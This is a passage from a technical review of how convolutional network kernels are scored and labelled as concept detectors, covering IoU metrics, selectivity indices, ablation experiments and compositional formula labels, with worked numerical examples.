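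Wang and colleagues average the scores of only the worst images for each class. On one dataset, PASCAL Context, their 15 networks had mean per-image scores between 46% and 60%, but all of them scored 0 on the worst 1% of images. If a kernel misses half of the images that contain the concept, even its average over the worst half is 0, so the share of images it misses is more informative.

Wang and colleagues also use per-image scores to find errors in the labels. If many networks score 0 on the same image, the annotators may have mislabeled it. One could check a probe dataset the same way, by looking for images that every kernel with a given label misses.

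### The share of images above a bar

Some researchers turn the per-image IoU into a yes or no before they average. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, changed the training of several networks so that each kernel in the top convolutional layers would respond to one part of one kind of object. To test the result, they associated a kernel f with a part k in an image if the IoU there exceeded 0.2, and calculated

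P(f, k) = share of the images with part k in which IoU(f, k) > 0.2.

A kernel's score is its highest P over all the parts, and a network's score is the average of its kernels' scores. On six kinds of animal from PASCAL's part annotations, retraining raised AlexNet's score from 0.35 to 0.65 and VGG-16's from 0.50 to 0.77.

A share is easy to understand. In the six-image example, the kernel's IoU exceeds 0.2 in two of the four images with the concept, so its share is 0.50. Misses lower the share, and large objects don't dominate it. But an IoU of 0.21 counts as much as one of 0.90, and a false alarm in an image without the concept doesn't count.

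The improvement in these networks is probably real, since Zhang and colleagues scored both versions in the same way, but the absolute values overstate how well the kernels match the parts. The images were cropped photographs of single animals, and the parts were large. A bird's "torso" included its neck and wings, so almost any large patch in the middle of the crop overlaps it somewhat. Zhang and colleagues also matched each kernel to its best-scoring part out of four or five, using the same images to choose the part and to compute the score.

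Zhang and colleagues call their threshold of 0.2 "much stricter" than the 0.04 in *Network Dissection*. The two numbers aren't comparable, because 0.2 applies to each image separately, while 0.04 applies to a score pooled over many images, including those without the concept. Suppose the kernel from the example also fires on 20 pixels in each of 40 further images without the concept. Its pooled IoU falls to 34/924 = 0.037, just below 0.04, so it fails the *Network Dissection* test. It would still pass the 0.2 test, because its IoU exceeds 0.2 in half the images that show the concept.

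The confusion has spread to other papers. A survey, *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (2018), gives 0.04 as a threshold for single images and then takes the share of images above it, a measure that Bau and colleagues never used. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019) keeps the threshold of 0.2 and attributes the metric to Bau and colleagues, while *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling* (2019) lowers the threshold to 0.01. At 0.01, the kernel's region and the part need to share just over 1% of the pixels they cover together, so the test mostly checks whether they overlap at all.

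Zhang and colleagues used a second measure that doesn't depend on IoU. They took the distance between a kernel's peak activation and a landmark such as the animal's head, divided it by the image's diagonal, and measured how much the result varied from image to image. In AlexNet, the retraining reduced the average variation from 0.146 to 0.091 on 30 animal categories. But for each landmark they used only the 100 images with the highest peaks among those that show it, so this measure leaves out images where the kernel responds weakly.

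### Average IoU for class-specific kernels

Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, wanted each kernel to respond to only one or a few classes of object. During part of the training, they let a kernel's output pass only if the image belonged to a class assigned to that kernel. They measured how well single kernels marked out the animals in photographs by computing the IoU for each image and averaging over all images of a class. For cats, the average was 0.47 after this training and 0.38 after ordinary training.

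These scores look very high next to the pooled values of 0.04 to 0.3 for the detectors in *Network Dissection*, but two settings explain much of the gap. Liang and colleagues let a kernel fire on the top 30% of its activations, 60 times the usual 0.5%. They also cropped each photograph to the animal. If a cat fills half of its crop, a mask that covers the entire crop has an IoU of 0.50, more than either kind of kernel achieved. A kernel that fires on a random 30% of the pixels of that crop would score 0.15/0.65 = 0.23.

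Liang and colleagues also report the share of images in which the IoU reaches 30%, which they call AP30, for "average precision". For cats, it was 86% after the special training and 70% after ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues calculated the same kind of share with a lower IoU threshold. Despite its name, AP30 differs from the average precision that researchers used in 2014 and 2016, which was calculated from a ranked list.

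Neither number measures whether the kernels are specific to their classes, because both use only images of the class in question. A kernel that fired on every animal could score just as well. Liang and colleagues measured specificity separately, by the mutual information between a kernel's average activation and the class of the image, which is how much the activation reveals about the class. For a small network trained on ten classes, the score was 0.16 with the special training and 0.11 without it. A claim that kernels are class-specific needs a measure of specificity over all the images, not just IoU over the images of one class.

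### Combinations of kernels

The zeros in the per-image scores might mean that the network fails to recognise many dogs, or that other kernels recognise the ones that the best kernel misses. Fong and Vedaldi tested the second possibility by learning a weight w_k for every kernel in a layer and adding up the weights of the kernels that fire at each position:

M_w(x) = σ(Σ w_k · [A_k(x) > T_k]).

The square bracket is 1 where the activation exceeds the kernel's threshold and 0 elsewhere, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. A position belongs to the mask if this number is above one half, which happens exactly when the sum is positive. A kernel with a negative weight can cancel the contribution of another kernel. If a kernel for fur has a weight of 2 and a kernel for cats has a weight of −3, a furry patch counts as "dog" unless the cat kernel also fires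 there.

Fong and Vedaldi learned separate weights for every concept, again using only images that contain it. Because most concepts cover little of an image, they gave errors on the concept's pixels more weight than errors elsewhere. For a concept that covers 5% of the pixels, an error on it counts 19 times as much. They also ran a second task, in which a combination of average activations had to decide whether the concept appears in the image at all. For each task and layer, they counted the concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single kernel on the validation images:

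| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation (set IoU) | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Classification (accuracy) | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

A single kernel is a combination in which all the other kernels have weight zero, so the best possible combination can never do worse than a single kernel on the training images. The failures in the table must therefore come from how the weights are learned. Fong and Vedaldi found that most of the failures involve concepts with only 10 to 100 training images, where the weights overfit, and objects that cover less than 1% of an image on average. Small objects are hardest in the deeper layers, where the maps are coarse, which fits the decline from conv1 to conv5.

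The combinations scored two to four times as high as the single kernels in networks trained with human labels, and five to six times as high in networks trained without them. Fong and Vedaldi conclude that most concepts need several kernels, and that the networks trained without labels use more kernels for each concept.

For segmentation, part of the gain may come from the activation threshold, which limits a single kernel to an IoU of about 0.055 for a colour that covers 9% of the pixels. A combination has no such limit. Eighteen kernels that fire on different patches of blue could cover nearly all of it, and none of them would have to be a worse detector of blue than a single kernel with a looser threshold. The number of kernels needed fits this explanation. When Fong and Vedaldi limited the combinations to the kernels with the largest weights, the scores peaked at 8 kernels for materials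 and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours, which cover the most area.

Map resolution also affected the comparison between networks. GoogLeNet's last layer did worse than VGG-16's, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to GoogLeNet's map having 7 by 7 positions while VGG-16's has 14 by 14. An earlier GoogLeNet layer with a 14-by-14 map did better than VGG-16.

The classification task avoids both problems because it uses average activations without a threshold and needs no outlines. It also counts false alarms, since half of the validation images don't contain the concept. Combinations also beat single kernels in this task for 85% to 90% of the concepts, so the threshold can't fully explain their advantage. However, Net2Vec chose the single kernel by taking the one with the largest weight in the full combination, then learned a new weight for it alone. That kernel isn't always the best on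 its own, so the best single kernel may have scored somewhat closer to the combination.

After negative weights were set to zero, kernels' set IoUs still correlated significantly with their weights in the combination for 82% of the concepts in conv5, but for only 47% in conv1. A high IoU in a deep layer is therefore a fair sign that a kernel carries some of the network's information about the concept, even when the kernel misses many of the images that show it.

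## Butterfly, bus and airplane units tested on all images and by removal

Researchers have recorded a unit's activation on every image in a large collection to measure how reliably it distinguishes images with the concept from images without it, and have switched the unit off to test whether the network relies on it. Even a high IoU doesn't show either of these things.

### A butterfly unit on 721,536 images

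Gale and colleagues recorded the activations of units in an AlexNet on 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. Unit 1199 in layer fc6 is the butterfly unit with a top-60 precision of 0.98. Its activation is zero for 72 of the 1,241 monarch butterfly photographs in the set.

The top 60 images include 59 of the 1,241 butterflies, and even a perfect unit could place only 60 there. The unit does have a real but modest shortcoming, which is that it is zero for 72 butterflies, or 6% of them. The network still recognised those 72 images, so it must have used other units to do so.

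Layers fc6 and fc7 are fully connected, so each unit takes input from the whole previous layer and produces one number per image. Such a unit has no activation map and therefore no IoU. The lesson still applies to kernels, because one can reduce a kernel's activation map to a single number, such as its peak, and then rank the images the same way. Gale and colleagues also recorded kernels in conv5, where even the most selective were poor at picking out a class of object.

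### A selectivity index based on averages

One of the measures that Gale and colleagues compared is class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS). It comes from Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, who adapted it from neuroscience. For each unit, they find the class of images with the highest average activation and calculate

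CCMAS = (μ_in − μ_out) / (μ_in + μ_out),

where μ_in is the average for that class and μ_out the average for all the other classes. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class on average, and 1 if it responds to only one class.

Suppose a unit has an activation of 19 on each of ten butterfly images. Of 1,000 other images, 20 give an activation of 50 and the rest give 0, so their average is 1. CCMAS is then (19 − 1)/(19 + 1) = 0.9, even though none of the 20 images that activate the unit most shows a butterfly. The score is high because the many zeros keep the average for the other images low.

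Gale and colleagues found a real case in unit 31 of fc7, which has a CCMAS of 0.94 but a precision of only 0.11, so about eight in nine of its strongest images belong to other classes. A unit can get such scores without unusual activations. For example, a unit that responded equally to nine of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and to nothing else would have a precision of about 0.11 and a CCMAS of 0.98 for any one of them.

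The index also depends on the number of classes. A unit that responds equally to two classes and no others scores 0.80 if there are ten classes in total and 0.998 if there are 1,000. A value of 0.9 is therefore more impressive on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, than on ImageNet.

Morcos and colleagues first average a convolutional kernel's activation map over all its positions, which favours large objects and backgrounds. A kernel with an activation of 20 at one of conv5's 169 positions and 0 elsewhere averages 0.12, while a kernel with an activation of 1 everywhere averages 1. So a kernel that responds strongly to butterflies and weakly to large areas of foliage could get its highest average from a class of plants.

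### Informedness and the base rate

To judge a unit on all the images, one has to choose a threshold and count both kinds of error. The hit rate is the share of butterfly images on which the unit fires, which is the same as recall. The false-positive rate is the share of the other images on which it fires. Informedness is the difference between the two:

informedness = hit rate − false-positive rate.

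Informedness is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a unit that fires at random, however often it fires. Balanced accuracy rescales informedness to (1 + informedness)/2. Gale and colleagues report an informedness of 0.91 for the butterfly unit, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 95.5%.

This seems hard to reconcile with their statement that the unit produces over 99% false alarms. But the two figures have different denominators. The false-positive rate is a share of the images without butterflies, while the 99% is a share of the images on which the unit fires. If b is the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false-positive rate, then

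precision = b·h / (b·h + (1 − b)·f),

and the share of false alarms is 1 minus this value. Monarchs make up 0.17% of the images, so there are 580 other images for each butterfly, and even a low false-positive rate produces many more false alarms than hits. A unit with a hit rate of 94% and a false-positive rate of 3% has an informedness of 0.91 in every row of this table:

| Share of images that show the concept | Precision | False alarms among the images on which the unit fires |
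|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 10% | 78% | 22% |
| 1% | 24% | 76% |
| 0.17% | 5% | 95% |

The last row reaches 95%, and the figure of over 99% is too high for an informedness of 0.91. With that informedness, the false-positive rate can be at most 9%, and only if the hit rate is 100%. Nine percent of the 720,295 other images is about 64,800, so if the unit also detects all 1,241 butterflies, 98% of its detections are false alarms. The limit is lower for a unit that gives zero on 72 butterflies. Its hit rate can't exceed 94.2% at any threshold above zero, so its false-positive rate is at most 3.2% and its share of false alarms is at most about 95%.

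The share can exceed 99% only if informedness is below 0.83, so the two figures may come from different thresholds. If every activation above zero counted as firing, the share would exceed 99% once the unit was active on more than about 16% of the other images.

Most of the images that activate the unit show no monarch, whichever threshold is used, but its response is still informative. At a hit rate of 94% and a false-positive rate of 3%, an image that activates the unit is about 30 times as likely to show a monarch as an image picked at random. The 95% false alarms would matter to someone collecting butterfly photographs, but a later layer can combine this unit with hundreds of others, so even weak evidence is useful there.

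IoU depends on precision, so it also falls when a concept is rare. If we treat each image as a single pixel, the unit in the table has an IoU of 0.91 at a base rate of 50% and 0.05 at a base rate of 0.17%. A kernel can therefore distinguish a rare concept well and still have a low pooled IoU.

### The kernels with the highest scores for "bus"

Gale and colleagues also tested units that *Network Dissection* describes as object detectors, including those with its highest scores for "bus". When used to classify whole images, these units had low hit rates and high false-alarm rates. The researchers reported the same for units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, and concluded that such networks "do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers".

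A kernel can easily have both a high IoU and many false alarms. Suppose 200 of 20,000 images show a bus that covers a fifth of the image, so the total bus area equals 40 full images. A kernel fires on 0.5% of all pixels, an area equal to 100 full images, and a quarter of that area is on buses. Its IoU is 25/(100 + 40 − 25) = 0.22, which is high by the standards of *Network Dissection*. The remaining area, equal to 75 full images, could consist of one patch covering 2% of the image in each of 3,750 images without a bus. If the kernel also fires in every bus image, its hit rate is 100%, but 95% of the images on which it fires show no bus. If the remaining area were instead next to the buses in the 200 bus images, the IoU would still be 0.22, but the kernel would not fire on any image without a bus.

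The results for the bus units therefore don't contradict their IoU scores. The choice of images can also make the test unfair to the label. ImageNet gives each photograph only one class, usually that of its main object. A street scene labelled "traffic light" may contain a bus, and a kernel that correctly responds to the bus is counted as a false alarm. ImageNet also has no single "bus" class, but separate classes for school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses. Unless the researcher merges these classes, a kernel that responds equally to all three has a precision of at most about a third for any one of them.

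The test also ignores where a kernel fires. A kernel that responds to the road under a bus could classify images well but have an IoU of zero. Firing on a photograph that really contains no bus is an error under either measure, since *Network Dissection* also includes images without the concept. Whole-image classification is a fair test of whether a kernel detects the presence of a bus, which is how most readers would understand "bus detector", but a poor test of the narrower claim that the kernel's activation mask overlaps with bus pixels. One could separate real errors from missing labels by checking a sample of the false alarms for buses that the annotators left unlabelled.

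### The airplane kernel as an image classifier

Bau and colleagues (2020) reported a much more favourable result from a similar test. They used a threshold of 23.4 on the peak activation of their airplane kernel, from a VGG-16 trained on Places365, and separated ImageNet's airliners and warplanes from its other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%.

Balanced accuracy gives the two airplane classes as much weight as the other 998 classes together. The paper's plot of the activations also uses 1,000 random airplane images and 1,000 random images of other things. The two classes make up only about 0.2% of the images in ImageNet.

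An accuracy of 85.6% corresponds to an informedness of 0.71, which is lower than the butterfly unit's 0.91. If the kernel made errors at the same rate on both kinds of image, its false-positive rate would be 14.4%. With equal numbers of airplanes and other images, 86% of the images above the threshold would show airplanes, but at ImageNet's base rate only about 1.2% would. So Bau and colleagues could have reported that nearly 99% of the images above their kernel's threshold were false alarms, and Gale and colleagues could have reported a balanced accuracy of 95.5% for theirs. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two papers comes from the base rate. A report on a single kernel should give the hit rate and the false-positive rate, so that readers can calculate precision for any base rate.

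The airplane test is still good evidence for the label. The images and classes were new to the network, and most ImageNet photographs show one main object, while the training images showed whole scenes such as runways and hangars. A kernel that had learned to detect only runways would probably do worse on airplanes in the sky. The test doesn't rule out that the kernel responds to sky or to smooth white surfaces, because few of the other 998 classes have such features. Comparing airplanes with birds, kites and boats would be a harder and more informative test.

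### Removing the most important kernels for a scene

Bau and colleagues then tested whether the network uses its kernels to recognise scenes. They set the output of one kernel in the last convolutional layer to zero for every image, without changing anything else or retraining. For each of the 365 scene classes, they measured how well the network could still distinguish that class from the others. As with the airplanes, they used balanced accuracy, so guessing would give 50%.

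For "ski resort", the four kernels whose removal did the most damage were those for snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers ranked all 512 kernels by this damage on the training images and then removed groups of them. These are the results on separate validation images:

| Kernels removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
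| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The two columns use different measures. The first measures a choice between two options, while the second measures a choice among 365, where random guessing would be right 0.27% of the time.

The same pattern held for the other scenes. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 most important kernels for each class, accuracy for that class fell to 53.0% on average. When they instead kept only those 20, it fell by an average of 3.6 points. They conclude that the object detection in this layer isn't spurious and that the network breaks scene recognition into simpler tasks.

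The 20 kernels also matter for scenes other than ski resorts. Overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points, or a total of about 250 points across the 365 classes. Ski resorts can account for at most 100 of those points, so other scenes must account for more than half of the loss. This makes sense if the kernels respond to snow and trees, which appear in many other scenes.

The experiment shows that a few kernels matter greatly to each scene. It doesn't show that IoU can identify them, because Bau and colleagues chose the kernels by how much damage removing them did. The four most important kernels for ski resorts have fitting labels, which is encouraging, but this is one example. The paper also compares importance with IoU across all 512 kernels in the layer. Each of the 365 classes has its own top four, so a kernel is in the top four for almost three classes on average. Kernels that were in the top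 four for more classes tended to have higher IoUs. Kernels that hardly respond to anything may explain some of this relation, since they would have low IoUs and wouldn't matter to any class.

Bau and colleagues tested IoU more directly in a network that generates pictures of churches. They ranked the kernels in one layer by their IoU with trees and removed the 20 highest. This reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. Other objects remained, and parts of buildings appeared where trees had hidden them. When the researchers switched on the 20 kernels with the highest IoU for doors, the network often added a door to a building, but hardly ever to a tree or the sky.

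Here the IoU score did pick out kernels with the expected effect. Comparing them with 20 kernels that score low for trees would show how much of the effect depends on the score. The result also doesn't transfer directly to classifiers. A generator kernel's activation helps produce the pixels it overlaps, whereas a classifier kernel responds to an existing image, and the rest of the network may not use what it detects.

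### Selective kernels and overall accuracy

Two years earlier, Morcos and colleagues had reached a more sceptical conclusion about selective units. They removed units one at a time from three networks: a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They compared each unit's CCMAS with how much the network's error increased when they removed that unit.

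Selective units were no more important than others. In the digit network, the correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing the more selective kernels tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. In the ImageNet network, removing selective kernels also did no more damage than removing others. Morcos and colleagues warn that methods which explain networks through highly selective units "may be misleading".

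Their measure of damage makes it hard for a selective kernel to look important. If a network distinguishes 1,000 classes and a kernel matters to only one of them, its removal can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 points. A kernel that makes a small contribution to every class can easily do more damage. This limit is less severe for CIFAR-10, where one class accounts for a tenth of the images, so it can't explain the whole result. (Morcos and colleagues measured the increase in loss for this comparison, which has no such fixed limit, but it is also an average over all the images.)

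Removing kernels by setting their activations to zero may also make unselective kernels look more important than they are. A selective kernel has an activation near zero on most images, so setting it to zero changes little on those images. A kernel with an activation of 5 on every image carries no information, but setting it to zero changes the input to the next layer every time. Replacing the activation with the kernel's average would leave this constant kernel unchanged. Morcos and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 and found that it did more damage overall than setting kernels to zero, so they used zero in their other experiments. They didn't report whether the choice changes the comparison between selective and unselective kernels.

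The study measured selectivity for the network's output classes and did not score kernels for concepts such as "snow" or "wheel". Morcos and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results apply to units that are selective for features. The two kinds of selectivity can differ a lot. Suppose a kernel detects trees perfectly, and trees appear equally often and at the same size in 150 of 365 scene classes. Its CCMAS would be only 0.42, because 149 other classes activate it as much as the top one does. The study gives good reason not to treat CCMAS as a measure of importance, but it provides little evidence about IoU.

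Morcos and colleagues also question the finding in *Network Dissection* that networks with more detectors do better at recognising human actions. Larger and deeper networks have more units and tend to have more selective ones, so size and depth could explain the relation.

### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the removal experiment but looked at each class separately. They used AlexNet and ResNet-18, trained on either ImageNet or Places. One kernel in conv5 of the Places AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a kernel that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the class "waterfall" by 50 points, and accuracy also fell for fountains and hot springs.

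Removing a single kernel from the tested convolutional layers never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point, which agrees with Morcos and colleagues. But for more than half of the conv5 kernels, removal lowered the accuracy of at least one class by more than 10 points. Both can be true because every class has the same number of test images, so overall accuracy is the average over the classes. A loss of 50 points in one of the 365 classes lowers that average by only 0.14 points.

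Some of the damage to the worst-hit class is due to chance, because it is the largest of 365 noisy numbers. Suppose there are 200 test images per class, and removing a kernel randomly switches 2% of the images in each class from correctly to incorrectly classified, and another 2% the other way. The worst-hit class would seem to lose about 4 points of accuracy. A loss of 10 points is well above that, and a loss of 50 can't be due to chance.

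Zhou and colleagues also had a better control than such a calculation. They rotated the layer's activations at random, as in *Network Dissection*, set one of the rotated channels to zero and rotated everything back. This did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing a real kernel did. Single kernels therefore have a special role in recognising particular classes, and the large drops don't come just from removing something.

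The paper also compares the damage with each kernel's *Network Dissection* score, which is the most direct evidence here on whether IoU predicts use:

- Kernels with a higher IoU tended to do less damage to overall accuracy when removed.
- They tended to do more damage to the class that suffered most.
- The second relation was weaker for IoU than for class selectivity. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a kernel for a concept spreads its contribution over many classes.

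The weaker relation isn't surprising, because a concept such as "bed" is useful for hotel rooms, bedrooms and youth hostels. The measure of damage includes only the most affected class, which suits a measure of class selectivity better than a measure of concepts.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to predict which class would lose the most accuracy when a kernel was removed. They trained a simple classifier on the conv5 kernels of three networks and tested it on those of two others, which differed only in their random starting weights. The classifier was right for 38.67% of kernels when given each kernel's IoUs with all 1,198 concepts, and for 38.08% when given its selectivity for each class. Two AlexNets have 512 conv5 kernels in total, so it made 198 and 195 correct predictions. A difference of three is much too small to show that IoU predicts better, but both do far better than picking one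 of 365 classes at random.

The classifier used the kernel's whole list of IoUs, so this result doesn't show how well a reader could do with only the best label. Even with the full list, the classifier was wrong about more than three fifths of the kernels. Some of these errors may be near misses, such as "hotel room" for "youth hostel", but they still count as errors in the accuracy figure.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a network with dropout on the kernels of conv5, which turned off a random half of them at each training step. Removing a single kernel from this network reduced accuracy on any one class much less, and *Network Dissection* found far fewer interpretable kernels in the layer. Overall accuracy was only 2% lower. The network had spread class information over many kernels, which suggests that how much kernels specialise depends on the training method as much as on the task.

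Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, qualify the results on single classes by pointing out that the class hurt most by a removal isn't always the one for which the unit is most selective. They also note a weakness of every test that removes a single unit, which is that if several kernels provide the same information, the network may hardly need any one of them, even if it depends on the group. This is likely to matter for concept detectors, since *Network Dissection* often finds several kernels with the same label. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Amjad and colleagues (2018) saw little effect of selectivity when they removed single units, but found signs that it helps when they removed several together.

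### Lowering selectivity during training

Removal also can't show whether a network needed selective units in the first place, because the network trained with those units and adapted to them. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed selectivity during training. They added the average CCMAS of the kernels to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α · average CCMAS.

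Training favours less selective kernels when α is negative and more selective ones when it is positive. Twenty copies of each network were trained at every setting.

In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, ordinary training gave an average CCMAS of 0.35 and a test accuracy of 51.6%. At an α of −1, CCMAS fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. Even at a CCMAS of 0.12, accuracy was no lower than after ordinary training. The other classes activate an average kernel about 48% as strongly as its top class does when CCMAS is 0.35, and about 79% as strongly when it is 0.12.

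On CIFAR-10, lowering selectivity didn't improve accuracy, but it did little harm. A ResNet-20 kept its accuracy when its selectivity was 2.5 times lower, and lost about 2% when it was about 20 times lower. A network similar to VGG-16 lost 0.5% when selectivity fell by a factor of 5. Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in every network, even at the smallest setting.

The penalty applied only to single kernels, so the network might have kept the same selectivity in combinations of kernels. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the weighted sums of kernels with the highest selectivity. These sums were also less selective after training with the penalty, so it had done more than rotate the activations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the highest selectivity they found was about the same at every penalty setting. This exception matters for concept labels because most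 object detectors appear in the last layers. There, the networks may have kept class information in combinations of kernels while single kernels lost it.

The experiments show that a network can classify images well without strongly class-selective kernels, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has. A network trained with dropout on conv5 can do without its bed kernel, whereas the AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues tested lost 23 points on youth hostels when its bed kernel was removed. Leavitt and Morcos didn't measure IoU, so we don't know how many concept detectors remained in their less selective networks. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests that class selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring" for understanding how networks function. That goes too far for the kernels of an ordinary network, because removing them harms performance on particular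 classes.

Selectivity may also matter at different times in different layers. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked CCMAS in four successive modules of layers in a ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch (one pass through the training images). It then fell quickly in the first three but stayed high in the last.

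At several points in training, the researchers removed kernels in order of selectivity and compared the damage with the damage from random removal. In the first three modules, removing selective kernels did less damage than random removal. The damage from removing them was greater early in training than later. In the last module, removing selective kernels did more damage than random removal throughout training. An average over all layers can therefore hide the importance of selective kernels near the output, where *Network Dissection* also finds most of its object detectors.

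Ranadive and colleagues also penalised selectivity in the earlier modules, as Leavitt and Morcos had done for whole networks. Applying the penalty from the beginning of training made the network significantly less accurate, while applying it from epoch 5 left accuracy about the same as without it. Leavitt and Morcos had found that a penalty could raise accuracy, but they used smaller networks and datasets, so the improvement may not hold for ImageNet.

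## Labels that combine concepts and kernels scored at weaker activations

Most of the labels so far were single concepts, and most of the scores covered only a kernel's strongest activations. A kernel that responds to many kinds of sports field may therefore get the label "bullring", and its weaker activations remain unexplained. Since 2020, researchers have tried labels that combine several concepts, and separate labels for weaker activations.

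### Formulas of concepts

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, labelled the 512 kernels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. Their labels are logical formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Like a single concept, a formula has a mask. OR joins two masks, AND keeps only the pixels in both, and AND NOT removes the second mask's pixels from the first. The score is the pooled IoU between the formula's mask and the kernel's activation mask, which uses the usual threshold of 0.5%.

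The probe dataset had 1,105 concepts, which makes billions of possible formulas with three concepts. Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search, which follows only the most promising formulas:

1. Score every single concept and keep the ten best.
2. Combine each of the ten with every concept, using OR, AND and AND NOT. This gives about 33,000 new formulas.
3. Score these and keep the ten best.
4. Repeat until the formulas reach the maximum length, and return the best one.

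The mean IoU was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with up to ten concepts, an increase of 68%. Formulas with more than ten concepts hardly increased the mean. Kernel 106 had an IoU of 0.05 with "bullring", 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. Its longest formula includes pitches, baseball fields and courts for tennis, volleyball and badminton, and excludes football fields and railings.

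### How OR raises the score

Suppose a kernel fires on 100 pixels of a small dataset. Of these, 30 lie on tennis courts, 25 on baseball fields, 20 on bathtubs and 25 on other things, and no pixel has two of these labels.

| Formula | Pixels covered | Shared with the kernel | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis court | 60 | 30 | 30/130 = 0.23 |
| Baseball field | 50 | 25 | 25/125 = 0.20 |
| Bathtub | 50 | 20 | 20/130 = 0.15 |
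| Tennis court OR baseball field | 110 | 55 | 55/155 = 0.35 |
| Tennis court OR baseball field OR bathtub | 160 | 75 | 75/185 = 0.41 |

None of the concepts fits well alone, but together they reach an IoU of 0.41. The score would be the same if the last 20 pixels lay on volleyball courts instead of bathtubs. IoU therefore can't distinguish a kernel with one broad meaning from a kernel with several unrelated ones.

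A longer maximum length can't lower the best score, because the search can always return a shorter formula. A new OR term raises the score when the kernel fires on more than J/(1 + J) of the pixels the term adds, where J is the current IoU. At the mean IoU of 0.059, this threshold is 5.6%, about eleven times the share a kernel would cover by firing at random. A common concept will seldom exceed the threshold by chance, but a very rare one can, because a single stray patch of activation may cover much of it. Such a concept adds little to the score. In the example, adding a concept of 4 pixels, on 2 of which the kernel fires, would raise the IoU only from 0.405 to 0.412. Chance matches may well supply the last terms in a long formula, but they are unlikely to explain most of the rise in mean IoU from 0.059 to 0.099.

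The 0.5% threshold limits scores for rare concepts, which probably explains some of it. An average scene covers 0.17% of this probe dataset (38 of 22,210 images), so no kernel can exceed an IoU of about 0.34 for it. Three scenes of that size joined by OR cover 0.51%, which raises the limit to 0.97.

### One meaning, several meanings or noise

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 kernels by hand to find out what the formulas meant. They judged that 88 (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 40 (31%) were polysemantic, meaning they fired for at least some unrelated things. Of the 88 meaningful kernels, 50 had formulas made of related words, such as names of bathroom fixtures, and 10 responded to a narrower version of a concept, such as water that isn't blue.

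The remaining 28 are harder to judge, because the words in their formulas have no obvious connection. One formula is "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which Mu and Andreas interpret as vertical rails, something Broden has no label for. This interpretation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the formula and the images. People can find a common feature in many sets of three things if they look for one. If all 28 of these kernels counted as polysemantic, the share would rise from 31% to 53%.

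Mu and Andreas also found that kernels rarely share longer formulas. With single concepts, 15 kernels had the label "pool table", and only 42% of the labels belonged to just one kernel. That share rose to 97% with three concepts and 100% with ten. They take this as a sign of specialisation, but it would happen even if many kernels were nearly alike, because labels that differ by a single concept, such as "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and "sink OR toilet OR countertop", count as different.

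As a stronger check, Mu and Andreas edited photographs according to the formulas to see whether the network's predicted class changed. A kernel for water that isn't blue contributes strongly to the class "swimming hole". When they made the water in a photograph blue, the predicted class changed to "grotto" in several networks. Another kernel contributes to "clean room" and also responds to igloos. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the predicted class from "corridor" to "clean room", but only in the network they had examined. These edits test a consequence of the formulas, but they are a few chosen examples, and an edit that also works in other networks may reflect a bias in the training photographs rather than the role of one kernel.

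The method also works on text, where each input is a pair of sentences and a concept may be the presence of a word. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, objects that Mu and Andreas did not validate "groundedness", meaning whether the explanations reflect the model. This is a little harsh, since they made similar edits to sentences, but they didn't report the most useful controls. One is to find each formula on half of the images and score it on the other half, much as Fong and Vedaldi did when they chose kernels. Another is to run the search on an untrained network, as La Rosa and colleagues later did, which shows what labels it returns when there is nothing to find.

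A high score also doesn't mean a feature is good for the task. In the scene network, accuracy tended to be higher on images that activated kernels with a high IoU (a correlation of 0.31). In the text network, accuracy tended to be lower on inputs that activated high-IoU neurons (a correlation of −0.60). Mu and Andreas explain that simple word rules can't solve the text task, so a neuron that such a rule describes well is probably relying on a shortcut.

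### Faster and exact searches

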